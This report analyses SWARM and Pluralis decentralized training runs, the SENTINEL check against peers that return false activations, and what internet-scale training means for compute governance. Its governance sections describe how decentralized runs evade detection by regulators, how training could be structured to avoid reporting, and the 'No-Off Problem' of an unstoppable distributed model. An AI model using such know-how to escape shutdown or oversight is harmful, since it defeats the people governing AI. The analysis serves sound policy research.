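Local updates introduce a weakness that SWARM does not have. An Agora peer that misses a round of averaging continues with its own weights instead of reloading the current state, and drifts from the other peers.

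The team tested mixed hardware and peer failures on the 1-billion-parameter model. Training stayed close to a run on uniform hardware even when the fastest peers processed ten times as many examples as the slowest. In a separate test, they made peers fail during averaging. Progress slowed considerably while fewer than about 85% of the expected peers completed each round, and recovered once the faulty peers were gone. Agora peers therefore shut themselves down after failing two of three consecutive rounds. The 85% threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from one run in which the type and rate of failure kept changing.

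In Pluralis-8B, the copies of a stage drifted apart slightly faster than their average moved. Avraham and colleagues concluded that more frequent averaging might help. Pluralis' *Training Architecture* describes a newer version of Agora in which peers average 5% of their weights every 5 steps instead of every 20.

### Larger models and the run of September 2026

Avraham and colleagues argue that training over the internet gets easier as models grow. They extend the square-cube law to stages with several layers and compressed activations, where the computation per number sent is proportional to the product of the width, the number of layers per stage and the compression rate. Developers usually make models deeper as they make them wider, and doubling both quadruples the computation per number sent if the number of stages stays the same. The compression rate may improve too. The 1-billion-parameter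 model needed 40 patterns and Pluralis-8B, at 2.5 times the width, needed only 51, though the team does not claim a general law from two models.

The exception is that a stage has to fit in a peer's memory, so a much larger model needs more stages. The computation per number sent then only doubles. Every microbatch also returns to its trainer after each stage, so each added stage adds a round trip, and the extra peers put more load on the shared directory. That directory was already a weak point in Pluralis-8B, where lookups became 9 to 10 times slower after contributors joined.

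Pluralis changed both parts for its next run, Pluralis-13B, which it dates to September 2026 and describes as a systems test. The run processed 62.4 billion tokens, about an eighth as many as Pluralis-8B. The new design has no trainers, so peers in the first stage read the training data. Each peer chooses the next one by the same speed-weighted rule as before and sends its activations there directly. To find one another, peers now depend on a central database on Pluralis's own machines instead of the shared directory.

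### Peers that return false results

SWARM's trainers detect when a peer fails to respond, but they don't check whether its output is correct. A peer could return random numbers to avoid the work, or corrupt its activations to sabotage the run. When every participant holds a whole copy of the model, the others can limit the damage by comparing gradients and discounting outliers. In a pipeline, incorrect activations go straight into the next stage and distort the work of honest peers. The error may become obvious only several stages later, and the wrong peer may be blamed.

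One solution is to have two peers do every computation, but that uses up half the hardware. *SENTINEL*, also from Pluralis, describes a check that needs less computation and runs on the trainers. For each stage, a verifier keeps a moving average of recent activations and gradients and measures how far each new result departs from it. It uses four distance measures because different attacks change the results in different ways. Flipping the signs of some numbers, for example, may hardly change their average size. Normal variation among honest peers sets the threshold for each measure. A peer that crosses a threshold five times is removed, although 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation. A peer whose result departs by more than 100 times the threshold is banned immediately.

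When a verifier flags a peer, it also warns the verifiers of later stages so that they do not flag honest peers that received the false data. In tests with up to 176 peers and models of up to 4 billion parameters, the method reached F1 scores above 90%. The F1 score combines the share of attackers caught with the share of accusations that are correct. Weaker attacks sometimes escaped detection, but they did less damage to the model.

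These results assume that the verifiers are trustworthy, that honest peers run the first and last stages, that attackers make up less than half of each stage, and that all peers are honest at the start of training. Pluralis-8B would have met some of these conditions, since Pluralis ran the outer stages and trained alone for the first 5,000 steps. However, Pluralis' *Overview* lists defenses against hostile peers as future work for Agora, although Agora's admission server does check that each new machine runs unmodified software. The newer design also removes the trainers on which SENTINEL's verifiers were supposed to run, so Pluralis would have to run them elsewhere.

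### Whole copies and rare synchronization

Other large training runs over the internet have used DiLoCo, a form of data parallelism, instead of pipelines between participants. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then calculates how its parameters have changed. The sites average these changes, and a second optimizer applies the result to the shared model. Senghaas (2025), in *DiLoCo-SWARM*, cites experiments in which synchronizing every 500 steps worked as well as synchronizing at every step.

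INTELLECT-1, organized by the company Prime Intellect, used this approach to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, twice as many as Pluralis-8B was trained on. Covenant-72B extended it to 72 billion parameters. Whole-copy training has therefore produced much larger models than pipelines over the internet have, but it requires far more from each participant. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* that its main constraint is the need to train the entire model at every site.

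By a common rule of thumb, training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, not counting activations. The figure for Pluralis-8B in the table below is for a middle stage, whose size can be calculated from the amount of data that contributors sent in each round of averaging.

| Run | Parameters per participant | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 160 GB |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1,150 GB |
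| Pluralis-8B | 0.9 billion | 15 GB |

A site can spread its copy of the model over several GPUs, but the largest of these models would need about fifteen 80 GB datacenter GPUs, whereas a Pluralis-8B contributor needed only one gaming GPU.

DiLoCo and pipeline training have different network requirements. A DiLoCo site trains a whole copy of the model and can work alone for hours before making a large transfer. Without compression, sending 10 billion 16-bit numbers at 200 Mb/s takes about 13 minutes. A pipeline peer sends much less at a time but has to exchange data for every microbatch, so it needs a steady, low-latency connection. DiLoCo is therefore better suited to a few well-equipped sites, and pipelines to many small machines with good connections.

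Senghaas kept SWARM's pipeline but used DiLoCo to synchronize the peers within each stage. Eight GPUs trained a model with 180 million parameters, split into two pipeline stages, and synchronized every 50 steps instead of every step. The perplexity was 30.15, compared with 30.22 for ordinary SWARM. Total traffic fell only moderately because activations still passed between the stages. The saving should grow with model size, since the number of parameters increases faster than the size of the activations. All eight GPUs were in one server, so the experiment did not test slow links.

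Agora is a hybrid of the same kind, with even less averaging. Its peers exchange the equivalent of one full set of weights every 400 steps, compared with every 50 in Senghaas's experiment. Agora also compresses the activations that limited his savings.

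## What SWARM means for governing AI through computing power

Governments that want to oversee advanced AI have few physical things to regulate. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Compute governance uses this hardware as a point of control. SWARM matters to compute governance because it does not need the fast network that has tied large training runs to a single site.

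### Why regulators look at computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs are detectable because they need so many chips and so much electricity. Computing power is excludable because a supplier can refuse to sell or rent out chips, whereas nobody can recall a leaked file. It is quantifiable because regulators can count chips and operations. Its supply chain is also concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC depends on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for datacenter GPUs.

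Governments could instead regulate how people use finished models. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules but consider them insufficient, because running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it, and thieves can steal the weights. They also warn that monitoring compute could expose private or commercial information and concentrate power, so they recommend excluding small-scale computing from compute governance. They add that some specialized models could be dangerous despite needing little computation.

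Legislators have turned the idea into compute thresholds, which trigger duties once the training of a model exceeds a certain number of operations.

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | the developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | the developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents |
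| Proposed treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | a ban on the training run |

The treaty is a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the treaty would also require owners to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A coalition of states led by the United States and China would then monitor those clusters.

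The United States also had a federal reporting rule from October 2023, under Executive Order 14110, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the American and European rules both relied on self-reported figures from developers, and that neither jurisdiction had an independent technical way to check them. The European threshold is also fixed, while the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months. The Act allows the threshold to be updated but has no formula for doing so automatically.

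### What SWARM changes

A compute threshold applies to the total number of operations in a training run, wherever they take place. SWARM does not reduce that number, so a run that would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in a datacenter would also exceed it over the internet. The legal duty stays the same, but a regulator may find the run harder to discover.

Most of that difficulty comes from DiLoCo and related forms of data parallelism, which have produced larger models than SWARM has. They can also keep training when a site leaves, because the other sites still have copies of the model. SWARM makes training similarly robust when the model is split across machines, so that no participant has to hold all of it. Machines of different speeds can share the work, and the run can continue if some of them drop out.

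This widens the range of hardware that matters. Sastry and colleagues wrote about datacenter chips, and did not expect the chips in phones and similar devices to suit training the most powerful models, because those models need fast connections. More than half of the contributors' machines in Pluralis-8B had gaming cards. The run weakens the argument about connection speed, but doesn't refute the prediction, because an 8.6-billion-parameter model is far from the most powerful.

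One enforcement idea that Sastry and colleagues list is a physical limit on networking between chips. Because of the square-cube law, a fixed limit would constrain wide models less than narrow ones.

### Distributed and decentralized training

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two terms that policy debates often use interchangeably. In distributed training, one organization coordinates work across distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. The main motive is that a single site may not get enough electricity. In decentralized training, many parties contribute hardware without a central organization coordinating them. In slides on the paper, Kryś and colleagues list SWARM, along with the low-communication methods DiLoCo and DeMo, as techniques that make both kinds of training possible.

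With distributed training, regulators still have a familiar company to deal with. Lennart Heim, a lead author of the 2024 paper on compute governance, and Konstantin Pilz make this point in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, which uses "decentralized" for what Kryś and colleagues call distributed. They say only around a dozen companies own datacenters that could supply enough computing power for the most advanced models, even by combining several sites. A government could monitor that few companies through chip purchases and information from cloud companies.

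Kryś and colleagues worry more about decentralized training. They expect it to spread advanced capabilities to more people, particularly if the companies that now publish their models' weights stop. Scattered hardware is harder to detect than a large datacenter. If no one is in charge of a network, it may be impossible to shut down when the model turns out to be dangerous or someone misuses it.

They do not conclude that governments should suppress decentralized training, and write that intervention may be unnecessary if the models it produces stay well behind the leading ones and defenses improve. They also see possible benefits, such as less concentrated power and access to private data that its owners would not give to an AI company. But SWARM does not keep data private by itself, because its trainers send the training examples to whichever peers hold the first stage.

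They think export controls on chips remain relevant. Low-communication methods change where people can use chips but not how many they need for training, and the largest companies can adopt any improvement that helps them. Europe's shortage of chips supports this view. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, estimate that Europe had the equivalent of about 123,000 H100s operating at the start of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. They recommend preparing for distributed training because it could combine clusters that are too small on their own, but it would not close the gap in chips.

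### The case for open training

Alexander Long of Pluralis views decentralization more favorably. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), Long cites SWARM as evidence that decentralized training is feasible and proposes networks whose contributors own a share of the model they train. Long argues that this would lower the overall risk from advanced AI. Contributors would know the training data and methods, which companies now keep secret, and would decide together how the model may change. Smaller countries could own part of a leading model instead of depending on foreign companies, and developers would have less reason to race one another if cooperation gave better results.

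The proposal also depends on nobody being able to extract the full weights. Otherwise, contributors could lose their income to a cheaper centralized copy, and a malicious user could remove the model's safeguards. Long has a commercial interest in the idea, since Pluralis is developing it, but acknowledges its main drawback, which Long calls the "No-Off Problem". A model spread across many machines keeps running as long as enough of them stay online to hold it. Contributors also have a reason to stay if the model earns them money.

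Pluralis-8B provides little evidence for either the benefits or the danger, because it was not strictly decentralized. Kryś and colleagues distinguish algorithmic centralization, where the model's copies synchronize through one server, from operational centralization, where an organization directs and monitors the machines. Pluralis-8B was close to algorithmically centralized, since only Pluralis's machines computed the averages, and it was clearly operationally centralized.

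Pluralis could therefore have stopped the run at any time. Every microbatch had to pass through the first and last stages, which only Pluralis held. Avraham and colleagues explain that Pluralis could also expel a contributor's machine by declining to renew its short-lived credential. The company kept records of contributors' accounts and machines and showed the run on a public dashboard, so a regulator would have known whom to contact.

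Pluralis's central role also weakens Long's argument that the risk is lower. The training data were public, as Long recommends, but Pluralis chose them, designed the model and ended the run. Pluralis wants to build a protocol without central coordination, but so far it has made its system more reliable partly by keeping control of it.

The original SWARM run was centralized too, in that one research team rented all 400 cloud machines. The method can keep running with only a trainer and one working peer per stage, but if only three of the 400 T4s remained, one for each stage, training would be about 133 times slower, and four weeks of work would take around ten years. Removing most of the machines would therefore stop the training of a large model in practice. It would do less to stop people from using a finished model, which takes much less computation, and Long's no-off problem is mainly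 about this second case.

Long suggests that, in an emergency, outsiders could join a dangerous run and ruin it with false gradients. This would work only if the network's checks on contributors' work were imperfect. Defenses such as SENTINEL would protect dangerous runs as well as harmless ones.

SWARM's developers had a more modest aim than Long's. They wanted to make large models accessible to researchers without dedicated clusters, and *SWARM Parallelism* gives research on less widely used languages as an example of work held back by the cost of experiments. Pluralis-8B only partly fulfilled that aim. Its contributors helped train a model that Pluralis had chosen, and Pluralis admitted only 208 of the 612 distinct internet addresses that asked to join, mostly because the run was full.

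A research group could use the published code for its own project. If it copied the Pluralis-8B arrangement, it would still have to supply 44 machines (8 for the first stage, 16 for the last and 4 for each of the five middle stages), besides hundreds of trainers. That is tiny by the standards of a leading AI company, but probably more than most university groups have.

### The distance to the thresholds

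The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token puts Pluralis-8B's training compute at 6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion, or about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/390 of the European threshold. Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/325 of the threshold. The rule leaves out attention and the forward passes repeated to save memory, which may explain the difference.

The total compute for the 2023 SWARM run is much less certain. In a separate speed test, the 400 T4s processed 17.6 samples per second. If each sample had 2,048 tokens and the machines kept that speed for four weeks, they processed about 87 billion tokens. The model needed as much compute per token as one with 13 billion parameters, so the total would be about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. But the paper's other tests used samples of 512 tokens, which would lower the total to 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The lower figure fits better with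 the team's loss plot, which ends at about 20 billion tokens.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives figures for other runs. The last two columns show how many times larger each limit is than the run.

| Run | Total FLOP | Proposed treaty (10²⁴) | EU AI Act (10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWARM, 2023 (estimate) | 1.7–7 × 10²¹ | 150–600 | 1,500–6,000 |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 (measured) | 3.1 × 10²² | 32 | 325 |
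| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 6 × 10²² | 17 | 170 |
| Upper end of the largest runs by December 2025 | 6 × 10²³ | 1.7 | 17 |

California's threshold is ten times as high as the European one. The proposed treaty is the only rule in the table that training over the internet has come close to breaching, and most of the growth in such training came from methods other than SWARM.

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading centralized models. In December 2025 they were still about 1,000 times smaller than the runs for models such as xAI's Grok 4. At those rates the gap shrinks fourfold each year and would close in roughly five years, though Epoch AI estimates five and a half, which would be in 2031. Decentralized runs could reach a fixed threshold sooner. Starting from a run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, twentyfold annual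 growth would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a year. Pluralis-8B doesn't show such growth, since it used only about half as much computation as INTELLECT-1 had in 2024.

Researchers disagree about whether the engineering would allow runs of that size. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a leading model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible. But Epoch AI's own article concludes that it is probably feasible if developers combine the available ways of reducing communication. The main doubt it raises is whether developers can gather enough hardware.

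The largest active network it found reached 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times less than the biggest AI datacenters. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸. At that speed, 100 days of training would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the European threshold but well short of the compute used for frontier models. Kryś and colleagues caution that such figures do not translate directly to AI, which has different hardware requirements.

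Long expects payment to attract far more hardware than volunteering does, and points to Bitcoin, whose miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts, about 70 times less. This comparison overstates the potential of decentralized AI networks, because AI chips cost much more per watt than mining machines. Epoch AI instead compares them by cost, valuing Bitcoin's infrastructure at about $30 billion, enough for roughly one gigawatt of AI datacenter and a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A model trained on that scale would still have been a leading one in 2025, but training it would take a network worth as much as all of Bitcoin's infrastructure.

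Interest in Pluralis-8B was much smaller. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP in the same 40 days, the run would have needed about 325 times as much computing power. If Pluralis's own share had grown in proportion, about 20,000 contributors' machines would have had to be connected at once, instead of 60. The 612 addresses that tried to join would have been enough for a larger run, but not one of that size.

### Oversight beyond the large datacenter

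Epoch AI expects decentralized models to stay some distance behind the frontier, and concludes that they limit which models a government can regulate if enforcement depends on large datacenters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) argues that regulators must design rules to detect and prevent illicit distributed training. It recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and cluster thresholds based on memory as well as computing power.

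Cloud companies could also help. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) found that it is probably feasible and practical for these companies to recognize training that a customer has arranged to escape reporting rules. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that checking customers' identities and monitoring workloads would help, but that work on both was progressing too slowly.

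A more ambitious option is to build meters into chips to count operations wherever the chips are. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governance and found that those most useful for verifying a treaty, including such meters, were the least mature. Ansari cites one estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If work had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Epoch AI projects that decentralized training would catch up with the frontier at about the start of that period if its growth continued, but doubts that it will.
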